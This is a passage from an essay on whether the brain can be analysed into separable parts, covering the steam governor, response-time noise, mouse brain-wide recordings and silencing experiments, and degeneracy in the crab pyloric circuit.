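The mathematical biologist Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, called the criticism "null and void". *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007) examined his objections. Mossio and colleagues rewrote the closed loop in lambda calculus, a notation for computable functions in which the same expression can act as a function, an input or an output. They argue that a computer can therefore simulate closure. They concede that no computer builds its own hardware, so in Rosen's strict sense the program would simulate a closed system but not model one.

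Palmer, Williams and Gatherer (2016), in *Rosen's (M,R) System as an X-Machine*, illustrate this distinction with weather forecasting, which they class as simulation, and rocketry, where the model reflects the actual causes. They judge earlier attempts to implement (M,R) in software inconclusive, and propose running several communicating machines in parallel to remove the self-reference. Siekmann (2017), in *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*, objects that closure does not follow from Rosen's construction and should be treated as a hypothesis for biologists to test. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, points out that the argument treats living systems as unchanging over time and independent of what they are made of. But Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, a paper on consciousness, still call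 the irreducibility of living organisation "a proven mathematical result".

I would not rely much on this proof, because its central premise seems to fail for computers. Even a sound version would show only that a whole self-repairing organism has some model that no computer can run. Vision or memory could still have an adequate computable model. To bridge this gap, Schierwagen says it "seems clear" that Rosen's complex systems correspond to Simon's non-decomposable ones, but he gives no argument.

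### The steam governor

Some cognitive scientists accept that the mind is a web of simultaneous influences and conclude that describing it requires different mathematics. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued this in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) by comparing two ways to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. A computational device would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a throttle correction, apply it and repeat. James Watt's governor works without these steps. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the throttle a little. If it slows down, the arms drop and the throttle opens.

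The governor's arm angle and the engine's speed depend on each other at every moment. Van Gelder thought that cognition might work more like this than like a calculation. The blog post *What else could it be?* (2010) summarises his view as the idea that cognitive processes are paths through the space of a dynamical system's possible states. With the linguist Robert Port, he called the cognitive system "a structure of mutually and simultaneously influencing change", and included the body and the environment in it. The philosopher William Bechtel, who quotes this passage in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the governor does contain a representation, because the arm angle stands for the engine's speed and the linkage uses it to set the throttle.

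Whoever is right about representation, the governor is a poor example of a system that resists analysis. Let *x* be the arm angle and *y* the engine speed, both measured as small departures from their normal values. A simplified version of the equations is

d²*x*/d*t*² = *py* − *q* d*x*/d*t* − *rx* and d*y*/d*t* = −*mx*.

Here *p* is how strongly extra speed lifts the arms, *q* is friction, *r* is the pull back towards the normal angle, and *m* is how strongly raised arms slow the engine. A standard stability test shows that the engine settles down if *qr* is greater than *pm*. Neither part is stable or unstable in the relevant sense by itself, but an engineer who knows how the parts connect can measure *p*, *q* and *r* on the governor alone and *m* on the engine alone, then predict whether the two will be stable together.

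The same condition shows how a local improvement can backfire. With *p* = 2, *r* = 4 and *m* = 1, the engine is stable only if *q* is above 0.5. If a machinist sees friction as a defect and polishes the hinges until *q* is 0.3, the hinges will move more freely, but the engine's speed will swing up and down more and more widely. Nineteenth-century engineers had this sort of trouble with governors and called it hunting. James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical analysis of governors in 1868. So a local change can make a system work worse even when the system is easy to understand.

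Van Gelder would probably agree. He recommended differential equations because they handle mutual influence well. His argument counts against explaining cognition as a sequence of separate steps. It gives no reason to think the interacting quantities are unknowable, though a brain has far more of them than a steam engine does.

### Noise in response times

The psychologists Guy Van Orden, John Holden and Michael Turvey thought they had found a measurable sign of interdependence. In *Self-Organization of Cognitive Performance* (2003) they distinguished two kinds of system. In a component-dominant system, each mental process mostly follows its own course and passes on a result. In an interaction-dominant system, the processes alter one another so much that nobody can divide the outcome into separate contributions. An interaction-dominant mind would not be "fractionable", the term Kelty-Stephen,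 Cisek and colleagues use in *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the mind* (2022) for a system that divides into discrete parts whose functions can be isolated.

The evidence came from long series of trials in which people responded to a signal or read words aloud as fast as they could. Their response times drifted in a pattern called 1/f noise, in which the strength, or power, of a fluctuation is inversely proportional to its frequency. Fluctuations with a cycle of 100 trials have about ten times the power of those with a cycle of 10. If every process added fresh random noise on each trial, one response time would not help predict the next. Physicists have found similar patterns in some systems near a critical point, where a small disturbance can spread through the whole. Van Orden and his colleagues concluded that cognition is organised in this way.

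Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Simon Farrell and Roger Ratcliff disagreed in *Human Cognition and a Pile of Sand* (2005). They argued that correlations with a limited span can look like 1/f noise, and that even true 1/f noise has several possible explanations.

A small calculation supports them. Suppose a response time is the sum of three independent fluctuations of equal variance, perhaps from attention, strategy and fatigue, and that none affects the others. The first fluctuation's correlation with its own past falls to 37% after 1 trial, the second's after 10 and the third's after 100.

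| Length of cycle | Power of the sum (10-trial cycle = 1) | Power of exact 1/f noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trials | 1 | 1 |
| 100 trials | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 trials | 76 | 100 |

In a run of about a thousand trials, the slowest cycle occurs only once, so an experimenter would struggle to tell the columns apart. The pattern is compatible with interaction-dominance but is not good evidence for it.

Supporters have since looked for a more specific sign. Espen Ihlen and Beatrix Vereijken (2010) agreed that 1/f noise alone is not decisive, and tested response times for multifractality, in which no single scaling rule describes the whole series. Simple sums like the one in the table should not produce multifractality, but Ihlen and Vereijken found it in many series. This is better evidence than 1/f noise that processes on different time scales interact. But it doesn't show how many processes there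 are, or that their interactions can't be written down.

### Brette and the missing program

Another argument concerns the connections between neurons. An engineer can set the weights of an artificial network to almost any values, and the neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, from his 2026 book, thinks this has misled people about brains. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in the 1940s that networks of simple on-off neurons can compute any logical function if someone chooses the right weights. Brette points out that this result depends on treating the neurons' activity as a state variable and the weights as parameters, so that the activity is the computation and the weights are its program.

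Brains have no such division. Synaptic weights change in lawful ways as the brain works, so they are state variables, like neural activity. Nor does Brette think that anything else programs the brain. The genome contains no list of weights for evolution to edit, and a cat can't rewire itself to play chess, because the processes that alter its synapses follow their own rules. He remarks that a pile of transistors isn't a computer just because it could compute anything if somebody wired it properly.

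Brette is right that the modeller draws the line between parameters and state variables. But treating a weight as fixed causes little error over short periods. Over longer periods, modellers can add an equation for how the weight changes, which makes the model bigger but still possible to build.

His argument has more force when applied to attempts to change a brain. A programmer expects an edited line of a stored program to stay edited, but the strength of a synapse is a state variable, so if someone increases it, the brain's own plasticity may then undo the change, build on it or adjust other synapses around it. Whether the change lasts depends on the rule by which synapses change, so anyone trying to improve a brain needs to understand that rule as well as the present wiring.

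### Chirimuuta on simplified models

Even a successful analysis may tell us less about the brain than it seems to. In *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists simplify twice, first by controlling laboratory conditions and then by leaving things out of their models. The models are often useful, but in her view they capture patterns that arise when scientists with particular aims handle the brain in particular ways. She denies that the models' success reveals a simple order beneath the brain's complexity.

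One of her cases is the "simple cell" of the visual cortex, which responds strongly to a bar or edge at a certain angle. In the standard model, the cell adds up light and dark over a small patch of the visual field, with positive weights in some places and negative weights in others. The model predicts the cell's responses well for the bars and striped patterns of a typical experiment but less well when an animal looks at natural scenes, so the cell seemed simple partly because the experiments used simple images.

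Some neuroscientists share the worry. In an interview with Middlebrooks, *Michael Breakspear and Mac Shine explain how brain processing changes* (2025), Shine warns that researchers who forget they are looking through a lens may mistake its view for the system itself. Breakspear nevertheless deliberately leaves out biological detail to look for principles that brains share with other complex systems. The two report a property of brain activity that stays the same from single neurons up to large populations, in several species. That consistency makes the property harder to attribute to one laboratory's choices.

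I think Chirimuuta's argument limits what researchers can justifiably claim from a model more than what they can build with it. Reverse engineering only requires enough understanding to rebuild a function. A model could leave out most of what goes on in the visual cortex and still support a working artificial eye. The danger is that the eye will work only for striped patterns.

### Networks with a few important directions

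Artificial recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another, are a good test of the claim about strong nonlinear interactions because they are nonlinear and heavily interconnected, and researchers can inspect every connection. David Sussillo and Omri Barak studied several of them in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). In one task, a network received occasional positive or negative pulses on three channels and had to keep reporting the sign of the latest pulse on each, which required remembering one of eight combinations of signs.

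Sussillo and Barak analyzed the network as a whole instead of assigning jobs to individual units. They treated its activity as a point moving through a space with one dimension per unit, and used a computer to search for places where the point would stay still or barely move. Near each of those places, simple linear equations describe the motion well. They found eight stable resting points, one for each combination, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Between them were unstable points that worked like mountain passes. A pulse pushed the activity over a pass, and it then settled at the next memory.

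As with the pendulums, the useful parts are combinations of components. Each unit may take part in all eight memories, so matching functions to units would fail, as Schierwagen says, but the network still has a short explanation.

Valerio Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) combined this approach with recordings from monkeys. The monkeys watched coloured moving dots and judged either the colour or the motion, depending on a cue. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of colour, motion and the coming choice. The researchers also trained a network of 100 fully connected units on the same task. Although the network had 10,000 connections, a few directions in its activity explained its behaviour. The network accumulated evidence along a line of nearly stable states. Both colour and motion always entered the network, but the cue determined which pushed the activity along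 the line.

### When the reduction fails

Later work found that such accounts can be incomplete or wrong. Christopher Langdon and Tatiana Engel (2025) studied networks trained on a similar task, using a method for finding a small circuit of interacting task variables within the larger network. In their networks, the cue inhibited the response to the irrelevant feature, a mechanism missing from the earlier account. To test this, they altered connections in patterns derived from the small circuit, and the behaviour changed as they had predicted. Marino Pagan and colleagues (2024) found that networks can solve a task of this kind by a range of mechanisms, and that individual rats seem to differ in which ones they use. An explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another network, or to a brain, that performs the same task.

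The task may also partly explain the small number of dimensions. A network that has to remember three signs needs little more than three directions. When Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed mice thousands of natural images and recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex, no small set of directions captured nearly all the variance. The variance along the *n*th most important direction fell roughly as 1/*n*. If that held exactly for 1,000 directions, the top ten would account for only 39% of the variance. Breakspear says that principal component analysis, the standard way to find such directions, gets researchers only "a little bit of the way". A short explanation may still exist, since a simple rule can produce complicated activity, but a plot of a few directions will not reveal the rule.

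Missing data can cause a subtler failure, in which a model reproduces the recorded activity but gets the mechanism wrong. William Qian and colleagues (2024) showed this by fitting models to the activity of only some of the units in artificial networks whose mechanism they knew. A fitted model could, for example, have a line of nearly stable states that the original network did not have. The researchers could spot the mistake because they had built the original. A neuroscientist who records a small fraction of a brain's cells doesn't know the true mechanism, and has to test the model by disturbing the brain and seeing whether it responds as predicted.

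## How widely is one task spread across the brain?

When a mouse turns a small wheel to report where it saw a pattern, activity related to the turn appears in most of its brain. But silencing most of the places researchers have tested on the surface of its cortex has little effect on its answers. Defenders of the interdependence view can cite the recordings, while sceptics can cite the silencing experiments.

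### Pessoa's entangled brain

Luiz Pessoa set out his version of the view in a 2022 book and a 2023 article, both titled *The Entangled Brain*. He bases it on three principles. First, the brain has "massive combinatorial anatomical connectivity", meaning that its connections offer a vast number of routes between regions. Second, regions all over the brain coordinate their activity. Third, networks or circuits carry out the brain's functions, so it is often wrong to ask what a single region is for.

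Pessoa thinks brain regions form temporary coalitions whose members do a job jointly, so what a region does depends on its current partners. He calls such a system "entangled", but he doesn't mean something like knotted threads, which a patient person could separate. In *Entangled Brains*, a post on The Brains Blog, he also distinguishes it from a merely integrated system such as a car, whose designers gave each part a well-defined function. An Aeon essay, which the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted in *Learning about the brain* (2025), compares this joint work to a flock of starlings, where one pattern arises from the behaviour of many birds and no bird directs it.

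Pessoa's main example is fear extinction. An animal that has learned to expect a shock after a tone gradually stops fearing the tone if the shocks stop. In a simple model, the thalamus relays the sound, the hippocampus supplies the context, the amygdala produces the fear, and the medial prefrontal cortex suppresses it. Pessoa objects that many more regions take part and that many of them are connected in both directions. The amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, for example, send signals to each other, so neither simply comes before the other. He concludes that extinction may come from several regions acting together rather than from each performing a separate step.

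Pessoa claims that many regions take part in a task and that a region's contribution changes with the other regions it interacts with. Whole-brain recordings can partly test the first claim. To test the second, researchers have to compare tasks or disturb regions.

### Two replies

In *Not Every Thing Must Go*, Trey Boone, Nina Van Rooy and Felipe De Brigard agree that the simple model of fear extinction is wrong, but they argue that the mistake was in the functions researchers assigned to the parts, not in looking for parts. Their counterexample is shivering. When the body cools, signals from cold receptors reach the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, which stops inhibiting a pathway to the spinal cord. Muscles then contract and produce heat, and as the body warms, the inhibition resumes. Every part of this loop affects the others, yet physiologists worked out the loop by breaking it into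 parts and refining their account of each.

They also think Pessoa treats being unable to predict a system as being unable to explain it. A mechanic may need diagnostic tests to find out why a car is malfunctioning, and may be unable to predict what changing one component will do. Once the tests are done, the mechanic can still explain the fault completely in terms of parts.

Shivering, like the steam governor, shows that loops don't prevent analysis, but it is weaker evidence about fear or memory. Body temperature is a single quantity with a normal value, so physiologists knew from the start what the loop was for. Nobody has an equally clear description of what the fear circuit controls. Boone and colleagues make a similar concession when they call it a "big, open question" whether anyone will find concepts that connect the workings of local circuits with behaviour.

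They disagree most sharply with Pessoa's proposal to replace categories such as memory, attention and emotion with complex behaviours that have an evolutionary purpose. They fear that neuroscientists would lose track of what they set out to explain, and they see no reason to expect the new categories to avoid similar flaws.

Shaul Druckmann and Nicole Rust accept more of Pessoa's picture, but in *Unraveling the entangled brain* they ask how researchers should proceed if it is right. They take the thermometer as their model. Seventeenth-century investigators began measuring temperature before they understood it, then used the measurements to improve the theory and the theory to improve the instruments. Druckmann and Rust want brain researchers to start the same way, by defining a phenomenon precisely, and they think recordings from one area are often good enough for that. For example, researchers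 first saw activity that persists during short-term memory by recording from single areas. Explaining how the brain sustains that activity may require data from several areas and better mathematics.

### A map of one decision

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), from a collaboration of neuroscience groups called the International Brain Laboratory, is the most thorough test so far of how widely a single task spreads across the brain. It combined recordings from 12 laboratories that had all trained mice on the same task. The researchers inserted 699 probes into 139 mice, following a grid instead of targeting regions they favoured, and recorded 621,733 units in 279 brain areas. A unit is a cluster of electrical spikes that software has grouped together, and some units mix spikes from several neurons. Only 75,708 units passed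 the tests for a well-isolated neuron, and the main analyses used 62,857 of those, from 201 regions.

On each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. The mouse got water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one. The patch ranged from obvious to invisible. For blocks of 20 to 100 trials, it appeared on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse could guess better by noticing which side was currently more likely. The mice chose correctly on 81% of trials.

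Some signals spread much further than others. The researchers could read the speed of the wheel from neural activity in 163 of the 201 regions. They could tell from nearly every region whether the mouse had just received a reward, though this may partly reflect licking, because much of the activity rose and fell with the tongue's movements, about ten times a second. Signals about the coming choice were also widespread, and some of the strongest were in the midbrain and hindbrain, which decision-making researchers have studied less than the cortex. With the other variables held constant, about 4% of neurons were sensitive to the choice in the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved.

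The position of the patch was the least widespread signal. In the first tenth of a second after the patch appeared, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished left from right once the researchers had controlled for other variables. The signal reached the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex after about 42, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120.

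The number of regions found to carry even this restricted signal depends on the method. Using one statistical method, researchers could read the patch's side from 40 regions. Another method, which pooled neurons from different mice, found a difference between left and right in 104. Such counts vary so much because combining more neurons makes a weak signal easier to detect. Suppose each neuron in a region fires slightly more before left turns than before right turns, by a tenth of its normal trial-to-trial variation (one standard deviation). The best possible guess from one neuron is right 52% of the time. If the neurons vary independently, the best guess from 100 of them is right 69% of the time, and from 1,000 of them 94%. Real neurons share some of their variation, so the gain is smaller, but with enough cells a researcher can read even a weak signal that comes from elsewhere in the brain.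 Using a new 1,536-channel probe, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) could read behaviour more accurately when they had captured more units (*Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*).

The data from Meshulam and colleagues rule out a brain in which only a few systems carry signals about the choice. The researchers also conclude that the data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems supports a given behaviour, but the recordings don't support that stronger claim. A region can receive signals about a decision without contributing to it, and the researchers say they could not determine whether the different systems make specific contributions to the decision.

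### Expectations in early vision

In a companion study, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) looked for the mouse's expectation about which side the patch would appear on. They first checked that the mice had such an expectation. When the patch was invisible, the mice still chose the rewarded side 58.7% of the time. A simulated observer that made the best possible use of past trials, and chose each side with a probability equal to the estimated chance of the patch being there, would have scored 61.1%. The mice seemed to use a simpler method, a running average of their own recent choices in which the influence of each choice faded over about five trials.

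The researchers then tried to read the expectation from neural activity in the pause before each patch appeared. They succeeded in 73 of 242 regions, or 30%. Chance alone would produce about 12 successes at the threshold they used. When they added data from brain imaging and applied a much stricter correction for chance, 58 regions remained, or 24%. They therefore report that at least 20% to 30% of regions encode the expectation. These include regions that handle the earliest stages of vision and regions involved in planning and movement.

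This matters for the interdependence view because a design with separate stages would add the expectation late, when the brain weighs the evidence and decides. Findling and colleagues think their results instead fit a design in which regions exchange information in loops and inference runs in all directions. They also found that changes in the signal in one region helped to predict later changes in others, and that these predictive links formed loops more often than they would by chance.

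Another possible explanation is that the mice leaned or looked towards the side they expected, and many regions only registered this posture. Using video, the researchers could predict the expectation from body position and movement in 38% of sessions. But after they subtracted the part that the video could predict, they could still read the rest from neural activity, so posture is not the whole explanation unless the mice also moved in ways the cameras missed. The researchers did not silence any regions, so the study doesn't show how many of them use the expectation.

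### Movement signals have a structure

Movement signals appear throughout the brain, but the regions don't all do the same thing. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, analysed more than 50,000 neurons in mice that heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked left or right. They used high-speed video of the face and paws to predict each neuron's activity.

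The video predicted activity best in the medulla, which controls movements of the face and tongue, explaining about 18% of the variation there compared with 10% in the midbrain. The regions also differed in timing. Activity in the motor part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, matched movements about 19 milliseconds later, as a command would. Activity in somatosensory cortex matched movements about 13 milliseconds earlier, as sensory feedback would. These are averages, and most areas contained both neurons that led movements and neurons that followed them.

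Many mice also fidgeted in ways that predicted their choice before they licked. To separate fidgeting from deciding, the researchers picked out trials in which the fidgets predicted a lick to one side but the mouse licked the other. In the anterolateral motor cortex (ALM), a frontal area that plans licking, neurons that tracked the choice outnumbered neurons that tracked the fidgets by almost five to one, while in the medulla the numbers were nearly equal.

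Wang and colleagues warn that finding a signal in an area does not show that the area needs it. They suggest that, with so many connections between regions, blocking every irrelevant signal could require an impractically complicated system of gates. It may be easier to let the signals in and keep them separate from the patterns of activity that do the area's own work. If so, Pessoa's principle of massive connectivity makes widespread signals weaker evidence for his claim that regions do their jobs jointly, because a densely connected brain would have such signals even if each region did its job alone.

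### Silencing one place at a time

To find out which regions a task needs, researchers can briefly switch them off. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues did this in a task much like the International Brain Laboratory's (*Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, 2021). Mice turned a wheel towards the stronger of two striped patterns, or held it still if the screens were blank. The mice carried a gene that makes certain inhibitory neurons respond to blue light, so a laser shining through the skull could shut down a small patch of cortex. The researchers aimed the laser at 52 sites in random order, each on about 1.4% of trials.

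The mice changed which way they turned only when the laser silenced one of two zones. Silencing the visual cortex on one side of the brain made the mice act as if they had not seen the pattern on the opposite side of the screen. Silencing a frontal area called the secondary motor cortex had a similar but weaker effect. The table compares what neurons in four areas encoded with what happened when the laser silenced each area.

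| Area | Neurons that encode the pattern on the opposite side | Neurons that predict whether the mouse will move | Effect of silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 25% | 3% | Choices shift away from the opposite side |
| Secondary motor cortex | 6% | 12% | Choices shift away from the opposite side |
| Primary motor cortex | Few or none | 15% | Mice move as often, but turn the wheel about 21% more slowly |
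| Primary somatosensory cortex | Few or none | 20% | No clear effect |

The areas with the most movement-related neurons were the ones the mice needed least. But across the cortex, the more accurately the researchers could read the pattern from a site, the more silencing that site biased the mice's choice. The timing also matched. Brief pulses of light disrupted performance if they silenced the visual cortex up to about 130 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, or the frontal area up to about 174 milliseconds. So a signal recorded from a region is sometimes a good guide to what the region is needed for, but researchers can't tell from the recording alone when it is.

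Zatka-Haas and colleagues also built a model that bears directly on Pessoa's claim. The evidence for a left turn is a weighted sum

*Z*ₗ = α + *v*₁*V*ᵣ + *v*₂*V*ₗ + *m*₁*M*ᵣ + *m*₂*M*ₗ,

where *V* is activity in the visual cortex, *M* is activity in the frontal area, and the subscripts stand for the right and left hemispheres. A mirror-image sum gives the evidence for a right turn, and each turn becomes more likely, relative to holding still, as its sum grows. The researchers estimated the weights from brain imaging alone. The weight *v*₂ came out negative, so visual activity on one side of the brain promotes one turn and suppresses the other. Both frontal weights were positive, so frontal activity promotes both turns, though one more than the other.

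To predict the effect of silencing an area, they set its activity in the model to zero. The model predicted that a mouse would turn the wrong way more often without the visual cortex on one side, because nothing would suppress the wrong turn. Without the frontal area on one side, it would more often fail to turn at all. The mice behaved much as predicted. For this task, a short sum described what two cortical areas contribute and what happens when one is silenced, even though both sit in a densely connected brain. The model doesn't specify the deeper brain circuit that makes the choice, so it explains only part of the decision.

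### What a null result can hide

If silencing a region has no effect, another region may have taken over its function. The other hemisphere is an obvious candidate, and the mapping experiment silenced only one side at a time. Druckmann and his collaborators had found this kind of substitution in ALM. A brief disturbance there changed much of the activity, but the pattern that held the planned lick in memory recovered with help from the same area in the other hemisphere.

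Lohse, Gauld and colleagues (2026), in *Open source laser-scanning photostimulation for neuroscience with Zapit*, removed that substitute by silencing matching sites on both sides at once. Their mice felt vibrations on the whiskers of both sides, waited a second, and licked towards the side with the stronger one. Only two of the 17 pairs of sites reduced accuracy when silenced during the vibration: ALM and the area that receives input from the whiskers. In a separate wheel-turning task, silencing frontal sites slowed the mice down, while silencing other motor and somatosensory sites made them react slightly faster. So interfering with a single region doesn't always impair performance, though a faster reaction isn't necessarily a better one.

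Bilateral silencing still cannot rule out substitution between different areas. Silencing two different areas together should ruin performance if they can substitute for each other, but should have little effect if both only receive copies of a command from elsewhere. Testing every pair of 52 sites would take 1,326 combinations, and nobody has done this for a whole cortex.

The laser also reaches only the upper surface of the brain. Zatka-Haas and colleagues suspect that deeper structures, such as the basal ganglia and midbrain, choose the direction of the turn, and some of the strongest choice signals in the International Brain Laboratory's map came from the midbrain and hindbrain. The "few sites that matter" therefore include only sites on the cortical surface, and the number in the whole brain is unknown.

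### When the task changes

These experiments support Pessoa's claim that a region's role depends on context more than his claim that the parts have no separable jobs. Which areas are necessary depends on the task. Somatosensory cortex made no clear difference when mice turned a wheel in response to a pattern, but its whisker area was essential when mice compared vibrations. Fixed functions could explain that result, since a whisker area should matter for whiskers. A change in how regions share activity in the middle of a movement is harder to explain that way. Chang and colleagues trained mice to lick a spout at seven positions in a row, and sometimes moved the spout backwards without warning. Patterns common to all the recorded areas accounted for 60% of the shared activity during ordinary runs and 73% when the mice had to change their plan. This looks like more areas joining the task, although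 a surprise could also send the same signal everywhere without every area using it.

Silencing a region gives better evidence that its role changes. *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex* describes experiments in which researchers silenced the primary visual cortex of mice, either from the moment an image changed or only from 200 milliseconds afterwards. The late silencing impaired performance only in sessions where the mice reacted slowly, and the mice needed the visual cortex for longer when their task involved more than one sense. An experimenter who had tested only the simpler task would have underestimated how long the mice needed the region in the multisensory one.

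## Can a system be explained once every component is known?

Researchers record from only a small fraction of the cells in a mouse's brain, so when they cannot explain what the brain is doing, the reason may be a lack of data. That reason is less plausible for two much smaller systems. One is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. The other is the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor for which researchers have a complete wiring diagram.

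### A rhythm in a crab's stomach

*Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* (More-Potdar and Golowasch, 2023) describes a ganglion of 26 neurons in the crab *Cancer borealis*. Thirteen of them form the pyloric circuit, which moves a part of the stomach that probably filters food. About once a second, three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order: the pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, then the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron, then the pyloric (PY) neurons.

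A pacemaker neuron bursts on its own and, through electrical connections, makes the PD neurons burst with it. Together they inhibit LP and PY, which rebound and start to fire when the burst ends. The order in which they rebound depends on several things at once. The pacemaker's inhibition acts fast and the PD neurons' inhibition acts slowly, so if LP receives too much of the slow kind, PY can fire first.

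In 1980 the neuroscientist Allen Selverston published a much-discussed article asking whether circuits like this one, called central pattern generators, are understandable. Four decades later, according to a history of the field that Byrnes quotes in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, the situation had "merely become more complex". By then researchers had mapped the connections, recorded from the cells and built many computer models.

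### Many settings, one rhythm

Part of the difficulty is that the circuit has no single correct setting. Each neuron has several types of ion channel, and its behaviour depends on their conductances, or how readily they let current through. Synapses have conductances too. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They ran all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from no connection to a very strong one.

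In 4,047,375 of the simulated circuits, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. All 15 were in the normal range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%. These percentages depend on which values the researchers chose to try. The circuits with all 15 features in the normal range included every possible combination of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals.

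In biology, degeneracy is the ability of different structures or settings to produce the same output. It can occur even within a single cell. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* (Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) describes it in a model neuron with only three adjustable conductances.

Degeneracy might mean that the settings hardly matter, or that they matter but can compensate for one another. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of two conductances is close to 10. One animal could have values of 1 and 10, and another 10 and 1. Each conductance then varies tenfold between healthy animals, yet halving either one breaks the circuit unless the other doubles. Averaging the two animals gives 5.5 for each conductance, and the product is then about 30, so a circuit with the average values wouldn't work.

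The pyloric circuit seems to rely heavily on this compensation. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) used machine learning to estimate which settings of 31 parameters would reproduce a real crab's rhythm. Most parameters could take a wide range of values, but when they picked each value independently from its range, the circuit rarely produced the rhythm. They also found a path between two very different working settings along which the rhythm barely changed, though moving off the path in some directions quickly destroyed it. So someone could alter this circuit much more without losing the rhythm by changing many conductances together than by changing one.

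Averaging fails in more realistic models too. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) describes 164 model neurons that all fired one spike per burst, while a model neuron with the average of their conductances fired three spikes per burst.

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* built 100 different models with similar rhythms and randomly changed the conductances of either the neurons or the synapses. In every model, changes inside the neurons disrupted the rhythm more easily. This may be partly because the neurons had 27 conductances to change and the synapses only seven. Still, a map of which neuron connects to which would include none of the conductances inside the neurons.

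### Differences that stay hidden

Measurements from real crabs support the simulations. Marder reports that any given conductance or level of ion-channel gene expression varies two- to sixfold between animals, but their rhythms all look normal at 11°C, the usual laboratory temperature. As the water warms from 7°C to 23°C, the rhythm speeds up but keeps its pattern. At higher temperatures it breaks down, in a different way in each animal. The temperature at which this happens also changes from year to year. Crabs caught in 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity by 31°C, while crabs from 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had robust rhythms, a difference that an experimenter testing only at 11°C would have missed.

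More specific interventions also have varied effects. *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response* (2024) reports that blocking a single ion current had substantially different effects on the rhythm's response to temperature in different crabs. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (Onasch and Gjorgjieva, 2020) examined 7,690 simulated two-neuron circuits with similar output and found that a change that hardly affected one circuit could badly disrupt another. But a fairly simple nonlinear formula could estimate how well a circuit would withstand changes to two conductances from its responses to each change alone. The combined effect of two changes may therefore be predictable even when it is not the sum of their separate effects.

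The circuit also fails in a somewhat orderly way in real crabs. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, sorted 94,844 short recordings from 426 crabs into 12 patterns of activity. Under extreme heat, acidity or potassium, the circuit always passed through intermediate patterns between its normal rhythm and silence. The length of its cycles became steadily more variable before it failed in acidic or high-potassium conditions, but not before it failed in heat.

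The circuit also depends on neuromodulators, chemicals from neurons elsewhere that adjust its channels and synapses. When researchers cut off this supply in 141 crabs, about 30% of the recordings became abnormal, and the average cycle took about twice as long. More-Potdar and Golowasch tracked the circuit's activity over the next day. The table gives the average number of cycles per second at 12°C.

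| Time after the cut | Supply intact | Supply cut | Cut as a share of intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.34 | 1.27 | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 1.27 | 0.36 | 28% |
| 6 hours | 1.14 | 0.33 | 29% |
| 24 hours | 0.92 | 0.48 | 52% |

Circuits with an intact supply of neuromodulators also slowed down, presumably because dissected tissue deteriorates, so the last column is the fairest measure of recovery. The circuits without neuromodulators regained only part of their speed, but the relative timing of their bursts returned almost to normal and they regained much of their ability to withstand heat. Neuromodulators would therefore have seemed much more necessary to an experimenter who measured the circuits after half an hour than to one who measured them the next day.

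Nobody fully understands how the circuit repairs itself. The leading idea is that each neuron senses its own level of activity and adjusts its channels to restore it. But *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) points out that each neuron would be just as active if the bursts came in the wrong order. It is still unclear how a rule that works one neuron at a time restores the correct order. Such self-regulation can also conflict with neuromodulation. In the models of *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate* (2026), combining the two carelessly made neurons unreliable, but they worked well together if the neuromodulation responded to activity.

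*Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (Schneider, Cronin and colleagues, 2024) reports an effect that may exist only in the whole circuit. At a medium dose, mixtures of neuromodulators made the rhythms of different crabs more alike, but did not do the same for the responses of an isolated LP neuron. Studying that neuron alone would have given no reason to expect the result.

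### The microprocessor

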